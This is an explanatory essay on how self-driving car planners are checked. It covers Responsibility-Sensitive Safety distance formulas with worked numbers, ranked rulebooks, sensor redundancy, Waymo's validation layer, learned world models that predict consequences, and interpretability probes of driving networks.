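The guard relies mostly on the network's own detections and overhead map, though it also uses radar to find solid objects that the detector has no category for. So in a good share of the crashes it prevented, the network had probably detected the obstacle and planned to drive into it anyway. This is good evidence for an outside check, because a few lines of arithmetic can catch such failures.

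A check can overrule a learned planner without replacing it. The fact check in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tests a planner's 32 candidate paths against stated facts about the scene. It removes any path that, for example, crosses the stop line at a red light or takes the front bumper more than 3 metres past the stated free distance. The planner then chooses among the remaining paths.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that the logic for switching between systems adds complexity and new ways to fail, and that research on driving algorithms tends to neglect these risks.

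### A safe distance, worked out

A checker needs a definition of a safe plan. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can rule out every crash, since a car with traffic on all sides can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it, so RSS requires that the car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Its five rules are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something others give, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

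RSS expresses the rule about hitting someone from behind as a formula. A car travelling at speed v_r follows another travelling at v_f. In the worst case RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate b_max. The rear car takes time ρ to react, and might accelerate at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min until it stops.

During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v stops after v²/2b, so the rear car needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min. The front car meanwhile travels v_f²/2b_max before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

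d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, any gap is safe. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_max is larger than b_min. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s² for the car in front, the formula gives these distances for a slower and a quicker follower:

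| | Response 1 s, braking at least 4 m/s² | Response 0.5 s, braking at least 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled before braking | 21.5 m | 10.4 m |
| Travelled while braking | 66.1 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe gap | 62.6 m | 23.9 m |

The slower follower has to stay 3.1 seconds behind, and the quicker one 1.2 seconds.

RSS also defines a proper response for when the gap becomes too small. After the response time, the car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts from rest in a safe situation. Whenever the situation becomes dangerous, the gap at that moment is still just long enough for the proper response, so the car returns to safety or stops without hitting the car in front, and the argument repeats. The same reasoning applies to each neighbouring car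 separately, so the software can calculate the maximum acceleration each one permits and use the lowest, without considering every combination of movements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rules as formal models, with safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

All of this depends on the assumed values. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, list the maximum braking of six cars, from 8.2 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.6 m/s² for a Porsche 911 GT3. All six can brake harder than the 8 m/s² in the example. If the Porsche uses its full braking, the safe gap is about 9 metres longer for either follower. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not claim to have a value that covers everything. If b_max were set to infinity, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, and the two gaps would grow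 to 88 and 49 metres. They want regulators to set the values. A written rule has the advantage that a regulator can look at the figure of 8, disagree with it and change it, whereas in a network whatever determines the safe gap is spread over millions of weights.

The rule about limited visibility applies to the case of the child behind the double-parked SUV. In its simplest form, it would cap the car's speed so that the car could stop before the point where a hidden person might step out. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 8.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, but only 3.9 metres from 10 mph. The system can apply this cap only if it represents the hidden area.

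*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS method, notes that the proper response may be harsh by other standards, such as comfort. In the tests in *The Safety Shell* (2023), RSS interventions required braking at 8 m/s², and the car could not continue its trip if an object stayed in front of it. The alternative in that paper runs several complete driving channels and switches between them according to their predicted risk. It braked more gently than RSS in most of the tests.

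### Ranking the rules

A single rule isn't enough to choose a path when every available path breaks some rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such cases. A rule assigns each possible outcome a number, where 0 means full compliance and a higher number means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above it. For a collision with a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranking rule.

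Suppose an obstacle blocks part of the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle above both lane keeping and clearance, the car can't choose to stop. If it doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, both ways of passing remain acceptable. Developers can then add a priority, so that the car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the boundary if clearance does.

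Strictly ranking lane position against water would fail at Elluswamy's puddle, just as fixed penalties do. But Censi and colleagues also allow rules of equal rank to be combined in a weighted sum, and they suggest learning some of the lower-ranking parts from local driving. A rulebook for the flooded road could put a clear view of the oncoming lane at the top and use learned weights below it to trade lane position against water. Censi and colleagues say that this kind of learning can't compromise safety, even if somebody feeds the system hostile data. The ranking does provide that protection, but only if the car correctly measures what the top rules refer to.

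Priorities also make moral choices explicit. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop in time and must either hit an object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane. Censi and colleagues say that this captures the idea behind RSS. This ranking isn't obviously right in every case, since it puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing total harm. But a legislator can read the ranking and demand a different one, and Censi and colleagues would prefer that national regulation, based on public debate, set such priorities.

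### Objects that perception misses

These rules take the positions of objects and lanes as given. If the detector misses a child, RSS computes no safe distance for that child and the rulebook records no violation, so a path that hits the child passes every check. The proof covers planning but does not establish that the list of objects is complete. Mobileye accepts this division and sets separate failure targets for perception and for driving policy.

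For perception, Mobileye's approach is to build two subsystems that fail in different ways. *AV safety demands True Redundancy* describes one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each able to operate alone. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), if each subsystem has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. A company can feasibly test for 10,000 hours. To be as safe without this redundancy, a single system, even one with many sensors, would have to average 100 million hours between dangerous failures.

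Independence is again the weak point. Heavy fog can weaken both cameras and lidar, even though they work by different physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim only for approximately independent subsystems. Redundancy also can't replace the rule about visibility, because an SUV can hide a child from every sensor.

Other replies try to simplify the checker's perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a fallback perception path that uses no AI and a switch between that path and the learned one. *Certified Control*, from MIT, argues that conventional runtime monitors are not sufficient for self-driving cars. It proposes that the main system give the monitor evidence that a plan is safe, such as selected lidar points showing that the lane ahead is clear. Checking that evidence is much easier than finding it, so the monitor can be small enough to verify. The MIT team tested this in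 simulation and on a physical racecar, which is still far from testing it in city traffic.

Checkers of physical distance are also not designed to catch errors of meaning, such as a misread direction or a scene element that the network has made up, as *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out. For example, a car that misunderstands a police officer's hand signal can keep a safe distance from everyone and still drive where the officer has told it not to go.

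### How separate is Waymo's checker?

That gap may explain why Waymo did not build its checker from simple rules alone. In August 2026, Waymo described the validation layer as "independent" and a "separate, AI-based safety system". The layer tests every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". A learned checker can judge situations that no formula covers. But it lacks much of what made RSS attractive, because nobody can prove by induction which trajectories a large network will accept, and its mistakes may be as hard to explain as the planner's.

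The validation layer's inputs matter even more. In the December 2025 design, the world decoder that generates the trajectories also supplies signals for validating them, and Waymo says its structured objects and road map make safety validation possible while the car drives. The validation layer therefore seems to get at least part of its picture of the road from the same networks as the planner. If the sensor fusion encoder misses a cyclist, the planner may aim for a gap that isn't there, and the validation layer may approve the path because the cyclist is missing from its inputs too. Waymo may have given the layer its own way of processing the raw sensor data, but neither post describes one.

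Waymo has other kinds of redundancy. Its cars use cameras, lidar and radar, which fail in different conditions, and carry two computing units. The units normally share the work, and one takes over if the other has a fault, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). Like Tesla's paired chips, the two units protect the car from a hardware fault but don't provide a second, independent interpretation of the road.

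A strictly independent check would need separate code and either different sensor data or a differently trained perception network. Waymo's validation layer could still catch many errors without meeting that standard, as the guard on TransFuser v6 did while relying largely on the network's own detections. The layer is best suited to cases where the system has detected a hazard but planned badly. It can still fail in those cases, since Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, which a check against traffic law should prevent. An outside evaluator could measure the layer's independence in simulation by deleting a pedestrian from the encoder's output, leaving the raw sensor data unchanged, and counting how often the layer still rejected a path through that pedestrian.

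## The case for a learned world model that predicts consequences

Under a rule such as RSS, the car plans for the worst case, which keeps the arithmetic short but leaves out how other people respond to what the car does. If the car edges out to pass a parked van, an oncoming driver may slow down or keep coming. Some researchers want to learn these responses from data, as Tesla and Wayve do, but keep the result in a separate part of the system that predicts what would happen if the car took a given action. A planner can then compare several predicted futures before the car acts, and in principle people can inspect them too.

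### Trying a plan before driving it

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe a planner of this kind in enough detail to follow a single decision. It drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and receives the true positions of road users, lanes and signals instead of camera images. Every tenth of a second it goes through these steps:

1. An encoder turns the scene into a latent state of 256 numbers. The system also keeps the latent states and actions of the last 1.6 seconds.
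2. The planner draws up 135 candidate plans, each a series of 16 acceleration and steering commands for the next 1.6 seconds. Most are random variations on its previous plan, and seven come from a network trained by imitation.
3. For each candidate, the world model computes the 16 latent states that would follow. This is a latent rollout.
4. Small networks read several estimates from the imagined states: the reward at each step, the chance that the drive is still going, the chance that a collision has happened, and the value of the final state, meaning how well the drive should go from there.
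5. The planner samples new candidates around the 16 best, scores them as well, and carries out the first command of a weighted average of the winners.

The score of a candidate a is

J(a) = Σ γᵏ·Sₖ·rₖ + γ¹⁶·S₁₆·V − 50·ρ(a)

where the sum runs over the 16 steps, rₖ is the predicted reward, Sₖ the predicted chance that the drive has not ended before step k, V the value of the final state, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The last term, ρ(a), is the predicted chance that a collision has already happened, averaged over the 16 steps. A collision that the model expects with certainty at the fourth step counts at 13 of the 16 steps and costs about 41 points. One at the last step costs about 3.

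### In the car, in a simulator, or only in training

A learned world model can run in the car while it drives, as in this example. It can also serve as a simulator in which a policy learns, or as an extra training task that developers remove before the car goes on the road. Only a model that runs in the car lets an overseer inspect a prediction when the car is deciding what to do.

*Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model, freezes it, and then trains a driving policy in the model's latent rollouts, where crashes do no harm. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA, the policy finished 63.2 per cent of the routes without an infraction, 10.5 percentage points more than the best other world-model system tested. After training, the policy can act on the current latent state without generating rollouts.

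*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese phone and car maker, describes a world model that generates video for up to seven cameras. In training, the policy proposes a trajectory, a simple vehicle model calculates where the car would end up, and the world model generates what the cameras would show from there. The simulator computes rewards from geometry rather than from the images, for instance by testing whether the car's outline overlaps another object's, so it detects a collision even if a glitch hides it in the video.

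After this training, the policy collided in 4 of 1,000 NAVSIM test scenes, compared with 12 for the best network without it, and made almost the same progress. With so few collisions, luck may explain part of the difference. The test also ran in a simulation built on the same world model. If merging cars are easier to spot in the generated images than in real camera images, the policy could learn to depend on that, and the test would not reveal it.

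Xiaomi's comparison with real cars is better evidence. The company ran six versions of its driving policy in the simulator and on the road, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that the two rankings matched for dangerous lane changes and late braking. (The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one scale counts faults and the other rewards good driving.) This supports using the simulator to choose between versions, but six is a small sample, and a correct ranking doesn't show how often the best version will crash.

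When a model learns to predict only as a training aid, it produces no predictions to inspect in use. Xiaomi's robot controller learns to generate future video alongside its actions, but in use it processes only the current images and outputs actions. The company's NAVSIM planner does run its world model in use, but the model only condenses recent camera frames into a latent state and doesn't predict a separate future for each candidate. Adding the world model raised the planner's PDM score from 94.9 to 95.3, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8, but the latent state gives an overseer only another list of unlabeled numbers.

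### A future for each road user

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) runs the world model at decision time and uses it to predict things people can name, such as the movements of road users. A first network detects objects from cameras and lidar, scores 256 standard trajectories, and keeps the best 128. For each of these, SafeDrive sets up what the paper calls a sparse world, which contains the car's plan and the surrounding road users. It predicts the movements of the car and the other road users together, so in its prediction the same oncoming driver may slow down for one plan and not for another.

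SafeDrive then estimates pᵢ(h), the probability that the car stays clear of road user i at time step h, for eight steps of half a second. The collision score of a plan is the product of all these values:

P = Πᵢ Πₕ pᵢ(h)

A second score tests whether the car's centre and eight points around its edge stay on the predicted road surface. In the street with the van, a plan that swings too wide might get factors of 0.99 or more except for the oncoming car at 2.5 seconds, where the factor is 0.3. An engineer can see from this which road user the system predicted trouble with, and when. The product of the factors is harder to interpret. With 20 road users there are 160 factors, and if each is 0.999 the score is only 0.85, although no one is in danger. The product is still useful for comparing plans in the same scene.

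SafeDrive reached a PDM score of 91.6, with 61 collisions in 12,146 NAVSIM scenarios (0.5 per cent). It took 67 milliseconds per decision, compared with 50 for DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses the same perception network but lacks this reasoning. On Bench2Drive, SafeDrive finished 42.4 per cent of the routes without an infraction, well below Crisp-Drive.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the sparse world with a dense one, a grid of features covering the whole scene from above. When each plan got a single overall safety score, both versions scored 90.9 for driving. Scoring safety separately for each road user and moment raised the sparse version's driving score to 91.6. Predicting objects made this finer check possible but did not improve the driving by itself.

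The readable predictions also seem to affect the choice of path. A better perception network raised SafeDrive's score by 2.0 points and DiffusionDrive's by only 0.3. Kim and colleagues conclude that DiffusionDrive's perception outputs don't directly influence its path. But the predicted positions only partly explain SafeDrive's choices. Discarding plans that overlap another road user's predicted movement added 0.1 points, while the learned collision score added 0.6. The collision score must therefore use information in the latent features that a person reading the positions would not have.

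Kim and colleagues report a failure in which SafeDrive plans to pass a stopped car whose door is slightly open, and hits a pedestrian who steps out. The plan keeps clear of the stopped car, but the pedestrian is not yet among the objects the model represents. The child behind the double-parked SUV poses the same problem, and a separate world model doesn't solve it unless the model can represent people who may be there. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to interpret cues such as the open door. They also say that their safety scores are proxies based on the model's own predictions, not formal guarantees.

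### Code for the car's own movement

Whether a pedestrian will cross depends on the pedestrian's intentions, but how a car moves under given commands is a matter of mechanics. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code WAM*, therefore divide the prediction in two. A learned network estimates from camera images how each plan will turn out among other traffic, and a short program computes the car's own motion. At each step of the program, a controller compares the car's state with the plan and chooses the commands, and a vehicle model calculates the next state:

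uⱼ = C(xⱼ, plan, time), xⱼ₊₁ = f(xⱼ, uⱼ)

The state x holds the position, heading, speed, acceleration, yaw rate and the change in yaw rate. If the car is turning left and a candidate plan veers right, the program shows that the car has to stop turning left first, which makes it sway. The same plan may look fine as a row of points on a map. The program also compares the resulting motion with the motion under the previous plan, so the planner can avoid switching plans every half second.

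Engineers can read this part line by line, work through a case by hand, and change the vehicle model for a heavier car. They can't do the same with CodeWAM's prediction of what the pedestrian and other people will do, which is harder to make and remains implicit in the network.

CodeWAM scored 93.6 on the original NAVSIM score and 92.1 on the extended one. Adding the program to DrivoR, without retraining it, raised DrivoR's score on the harder two-stage test from 54.6 to 56.7. Part of this gain comes from the scoring formula, because the extended score rewards agreement between consecutive plans and measures it using the same four quantities as the program (acceleration, jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration). The benchmark also moves the car with its own controller and a simple vehicle model, and a real car on a wet road can behave differently from that model's equations.

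### Comparing predictions with what happened

A separate world model makes forecasts that the car's sensors can confirm or contradict a moment later. How useful this comparison is depends on the form of the forecast:

| Form of prediction | What a person can read | Later comparison | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Imagined camera images | Image with image | Small physical errors in a convincing picture |
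| Latent state | Nothing directly | Predicted numbers with newly encoded ones | Whatever the encoder leaves out |
| Objects | Who will be where, and when | Predicted with detected position | People and things the detector never found |
| Code for the car's own motion | Speed, heading, acceleration | Predicted with measured motion | Everyone else on the road |

Object predictions are the easiest to audit. If the model predicts that a cyclist will be 1 metre from the kerb and the detector then places the cyclist 2.5 metres from it, an engineer can see that the prediction for that cyclist was off by 1.5 metres. SAFER's training compares predicted latent states with the ones the encoder later produces, but the result is a distance between two lists of 256 numbers, and an engineer can't tell from that distance what the model got wrong.

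People can watch a video prediction, but software still has to extract the objects from it. When Xiaomi tested how well its video model keeps track of an object over time, the overlap between the object's predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.67 at the reference frame to 0.55 ten frames later and 0.17 after thirty.

All these comparisons share a limit, because the car carries out only one plan. If it brakes, its sensors record what follows, but they can't record what would have followed if it had pulled out. Qu and colleagues point out that models trained on recorded driving can be wrong about these alternatives. A long log of accurate forecasts is therefore good evidence about plans like the ones the car chose, but weak evidence about the ones it rejected.

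### When the planner finds the model's mistakes

Prediction errors grow as a rollout gets longer. If each step of a tenth of a second adds 1 centimetre of error and enlarges the existing error by 10 per cent, the error after n steps is (1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1 centimetres, which is 36 centimetres after 1.6 seconds and 4.4 metres after 4 seconds. Crisp-Drive tries to limit this growth by blending each predicted state with information from several earlier ones. SAFER stops its rollout at 1.6 seconds and uses a single value estimate for everything later. At 50 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needs to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so much of what matters in traffic depends on the value estimate.

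Choosing between plans makes the errors worse. A plan can get the top score because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose all 135 candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The highest score will still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. More generally, write the score as J(a) = J\*(a) + e(a), where J\* is the plan's true value and e the model's error. Let â be the plan with the highest score and a\* the plan that is really best. Since J(â) is at least J(a\*), it follows that

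J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*)

The loss can't exceed the difference between two errors, but the planner tends to choose a plan â whose error e(â) is large. Statisticians call this tendency the optimizer's curse.

Qu and colleagues compared two systems on 76 simulated routes. One was an imitation network that copied an expert, and the other was a planner that used the world model to predict the consequences of its plans, but without the collision penalty. The planner completed more of each route, but it ran 5.7 red lights per 100 km instead of 1.3 and ignored 8.0 stop signs instead of 0.5. Its overall driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was no better than the network's (0.62 against 0.65).

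The model had already trained on about 30,000 simulated collisions, most of them by half-trained drivers, because recordings of competent driving contain few crashes. Adding the collision penalty raised the driving score to 0.70 and cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km. Another 28 hours of simulated driving, in which the model learned from the planner's mistakes, raised the score to 0.77, brought red-light running back to 1.3 and cut pedestrian collisions to 8.8. That is still a terrible record, even in dense simulated traffic. The last improvement also didn't appear in the two towns where the model had never trained.

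CodeWAM uses a simpler defence, keeping its default plan unless another plan's predicted outcome is better by a set margin, which Chen and colleagues choose using measured prediction errors. They also tested giving a planner more options. Giving DrivoR 64 candidates instead of one raised its two-stage score from 40.0 to 54.6, with little gain after 16, but the share of consecutive plans that agreed fell from 45 to 40 per cent. The learned score didn't measure this agreement, and the program restored what was lost.

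*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that training can't be expected to remove the problem entirely. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in the real environment. If policies may change their behaviour over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or assigns them all the same value. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. The theorem shows only that a wrongly ordered pair exists, so a planner may never find it and the loss may be small. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which large reversals can't occur, which supports keeping rollouts short.

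*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose world model predicted the wrong physics. The robot's policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose because, in the model, the box then jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the recordings. This kind of repair works well for overrated plans, since those are the ones a planner chooses. On a public road, though, it would mean driving a plan that the model wrongly rates as safe. *HaWMPO* (2026), also for robots, takes a more cautious approach. It scores how hallucinated an imagined sequence is and uses that score to limit the sequence's influence on training.

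A model can also reverse cause and effect. In recorded driving, hard braking often comes just before a crash, so a network that predicts collisions may learn that braking makes them more likely. Qu and colleagues correct for this in training by penalising the network whenever adding more braking to a plan raises its predicted risk.

These errors may not be visible in a generated video. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing whether policies rank in the same order in a simulator as in the real world, and then letting a policy search for the simulator's mistakes. Xiaomi's comparison of six versions is a test of the first kind. The test would be more demanding if the policies had trained for a long time inside the simulator, because they could have learned its errors.

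## Does a network trained to drive contain a model of the road?

A driving policy with no separate world model may still have learned much of what such a model would contain. It is hard to copy good drivers without anticipating, at least to some extent, what other cars will do, and that knowledge would have to be stored in the network's weights. But people who say that a network "contains a model of the road" can mean three different things.

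People who say a driving network contains a model of the road may mean only that someone can decode facts about the road from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a plan. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe. They leave the network unchanged and fit a simple formula, w·h + b, that estimates something like the speed of the car ahead from the activations h. If the estimate is good, the activations contain that information. But the information may be almost as easy to get from the network's input, so researchers should compare the result with that of a probe fitted to the input itself.

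A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the plan changes as expected. In activation patching, for example, they copy activations from one input into the calculation for another. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes an earlier study that used both probing and patching on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. A probe could read the best move several turns ahead from the network's activations, and patching showed that in some positions the program's choice depended on that information. So a network can learn to look ahead without being programmed to.

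The strongest claim is that the network's internal representations form a coherent model that still works in situations unlike the training data. Suppose a network passes parked vans slowly. Researchers use a probe to find "van on the right" in its activations, and when they erase that signal, the planned speed goes up. If the same network passes a tall hedge at full speed, it has learned something about vans but not the general fact that people may be hidden behind things that block its view.

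### What the theorems prove

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that sufficiently capable agents can't avoid learning a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and acts to reach it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can put goals to the agent can then work out P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

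√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent choices, so nobody has to look inside the network. Say we want to know how often hard braking on a certain wet street stops the car before the line. We ask the agent to either signal left and then brake there 100 times with at most k successes, or signal right and then brake there 100 times with more than k successes. A capable agent signals for whichever outcome is more likely. If it signals right when k is below 80 and left when k is higher, the braking works about 80 per cent of the time.

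With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in that 80 per cent is at most 6 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1 per cent, the bound is 1.5 points, more than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. This matters for driving, where rare events include a child running out from behind a van.

The theorem also assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, whose probabilities never change, and in which every state can be reached from every other. But some people on a road are hidden from view, and a car can't recover from a fatal crash. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of the world or act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The goals still refer to the true state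 of the world, even when the agent can't see it. The agent also has unlimited time, so it can succeed by moving at random after its first choice. A driver is nearly always short of time, and Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if the agent is penalized for slowness.

The biggest gap is in the range of goals. An imitation policy receives a route and reproduces what a human driver would do over the next few seconds. It never has to choose between 80 successes and 81. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if an agent is perfect only at goals it can reach in a single step, its choices reveal nothing about the world's probabilities. A planner with a four-second path looks further ahead than that, but its goals are far less varied than the main theorem requires. So the theorem doesn't establish that such a policy contains a world model, but it doesn't rule one out either.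 In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), considers changes in the world instead of changes in the goal. It proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of such changes must have learned what causes what. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as a diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes. A policy that goes wrong when something about the road changes therefore either lacks part of the model or isn't using it. This is the more practical result, because engineers can change the road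 in a simulator and watch how the policy drives.

### Inside a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined a planner they had built to be easy to study. It receives the image from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction (left, right or straight). The planner combines the motion and the instruction into a query of 384 numbers, then updates the query over four rounds with information from 1,024 patches of the image. It turns the result into 50 candidate five-second paths and picks the one with the best score. On Waymo's open dataset of difficult scenes, its paths were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.49 for DrivoR trained on the same data.

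A single number in the query can respond to several unrelated things. To separate them, Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the query x (after some rescaling) as a list of features z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x, 24)), x̂ = W₂z

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. TopK keeps the 24 largest of 384 values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features are active at once, each has to represent something that recurs across many scenes. Training doesn't require features to match concepts that people have words for, so researchers have to look at the scenes that activate a feature and work out what those scenes have in common.

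Features that tended to be active in the same scenes formed four clusters, which corresponded to left turns, right turns, slow or stationary driving on a straight route, and fast straight driving. The researchers had not used the route instruction to form the clusters, but when they assigned each scene to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the instruction 98.3 per cent of the time (99.8 for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right).

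But the route instruction and the car's speed are both inputs to the planner. The clusters show that both remain in an orderly form after four rounds of processing, which is useful for anyone who wants to read the query, but they don't show that the planner inferred anything about the road.

The next experiment is more informative. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route instructions and two versions of the car's past motion, one standing still and one moving steadily at about 21 km/h. They then divided the variation in the features among its sources:

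| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction, past motion and their combination | 67.0% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, motion or both | 18.5% |

The combined share is desirable because a red light should matter more to a moving car than to a stationary one. The image plays some part in about a third of the variation, and the other two thirds does not depend on it. These shares depend on the test, which compared two very different histories, standing still and driving. With a narrower range of speeds, the image would have explained a larger share. Even a small share can be important, since a red light needs to change only a few features to stop the car.

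To check this, the researchers altered the camera image with an image editor and kept everything else the same. In one scene, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and a few features shifted strongly. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. This is direct evidence that the planner's output depends on the camera image. But one clearly visible added stop sign barely shortened the path, and in another image the editor also removed some parked cars by mistake.

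Changing the image shows that the planner responds to a red light, but not which features are responsible. To find those, Gagvani and colleagues steered single features by raising one value in z, rebuilding the query and running the rest of the planner. Some features had reliable effects; raising feature 137, for example, consistently increased braking in the scenes where it was normally most active. But a label based on when a feature is active is a poor guide to what the feature does. The features that responded most to a new red light, stop sign or pedestrian were only slightly more likely to be the ones that affected braking. A feature's response and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give about 50, and their correlation was 0.172, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. For the sharpness of turns, only 40 per cent of features,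 when raised, had an effect in the direction that their normal association with the path suggested.

Steering one feature at a time also misses how features work together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested language models and found that changing two parts at once made interactions between them over ten times more visible in 171 of 185 runs. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) looks for small groups of features behind each planning output of a driving model. Gagvani and colleagues ran only open-loop tests, so nobody knows how the car would drive with a feature turned up.

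### What the activations contain about other cars

A car's own speed and route are easy to represent because the system receives them directly. Other people's movements are harder to represent, and they matter more for avoiding a crash.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) tested vision-language models, the kind of network that Waymo uses for rare scenes. Most were general-purpose models. From five video frames, probes could estimate the car's own speed to within about 5 km/h, while the models' answers in words were off by 10 to 17 km/h. Probes on six models were less successful with the speed of a marked vehicle, although they only had to classify it as stopped, slow or faster. They scored between 29 and 50, where random guessing would score 33. Shuffling the earlier frames usually made little difference to the models' answers, which suggests that the models hardly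 used the order of events.

Alpamayo-1.5, a model built for driving, did better. A probe scored 61 on the marked vehicle's speed, although the model's own answers scored only 30. This shows that the speed can be decoded, but the test didn't involve the part of Alpamayo that produces driving actions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the speed to drive. Winter and colleagues also showed why recovering an input proves little. When they wrote the car's speed into the prompt, probes for that speed scored 95 to 97 from a single frame. When they wrote in a false speed, the models mostly followed it and scored worse than chance, even though the video contradicted it.

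*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving policies, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, and a third model that predicted the paths of several vehicles at once. All three received the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so the study tested their prediction of movement separately from perception. Probes were used to predict where a nearby vehicle would be on a coarse grid one to four seconds later. They did better with the networks' activations than with the raw input, so training had added some prediction. For the imitation policy, the improvement was largest for easy cases such as vehicles going straight.

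With more training data, the policies got better at discounting distant vehicles, but they didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Before collisions, the signal for nearby vehicles became strong only in the last second. That is too late to stop at 50 km/h, when a car covers 14 metres in a second and needs more than 20 to stop.

Jeon and colleagues then tested whether the networks use their predictions about other vehicles. They altered the activations for one vehicle to move its predicted position, either into the car's path or from a wrong position to the right one. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for the third model. A policy that merely reacted to its own speed would not behave like this, and the result is the best evidence here that driving networks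 use such predictions. The evidence is limited because the researchers read the new plan from the activations with another probe and didn't let the car drive it. Also, only 34 of the cases involved correcting a mistake.

### Shortcuts in recorded driving

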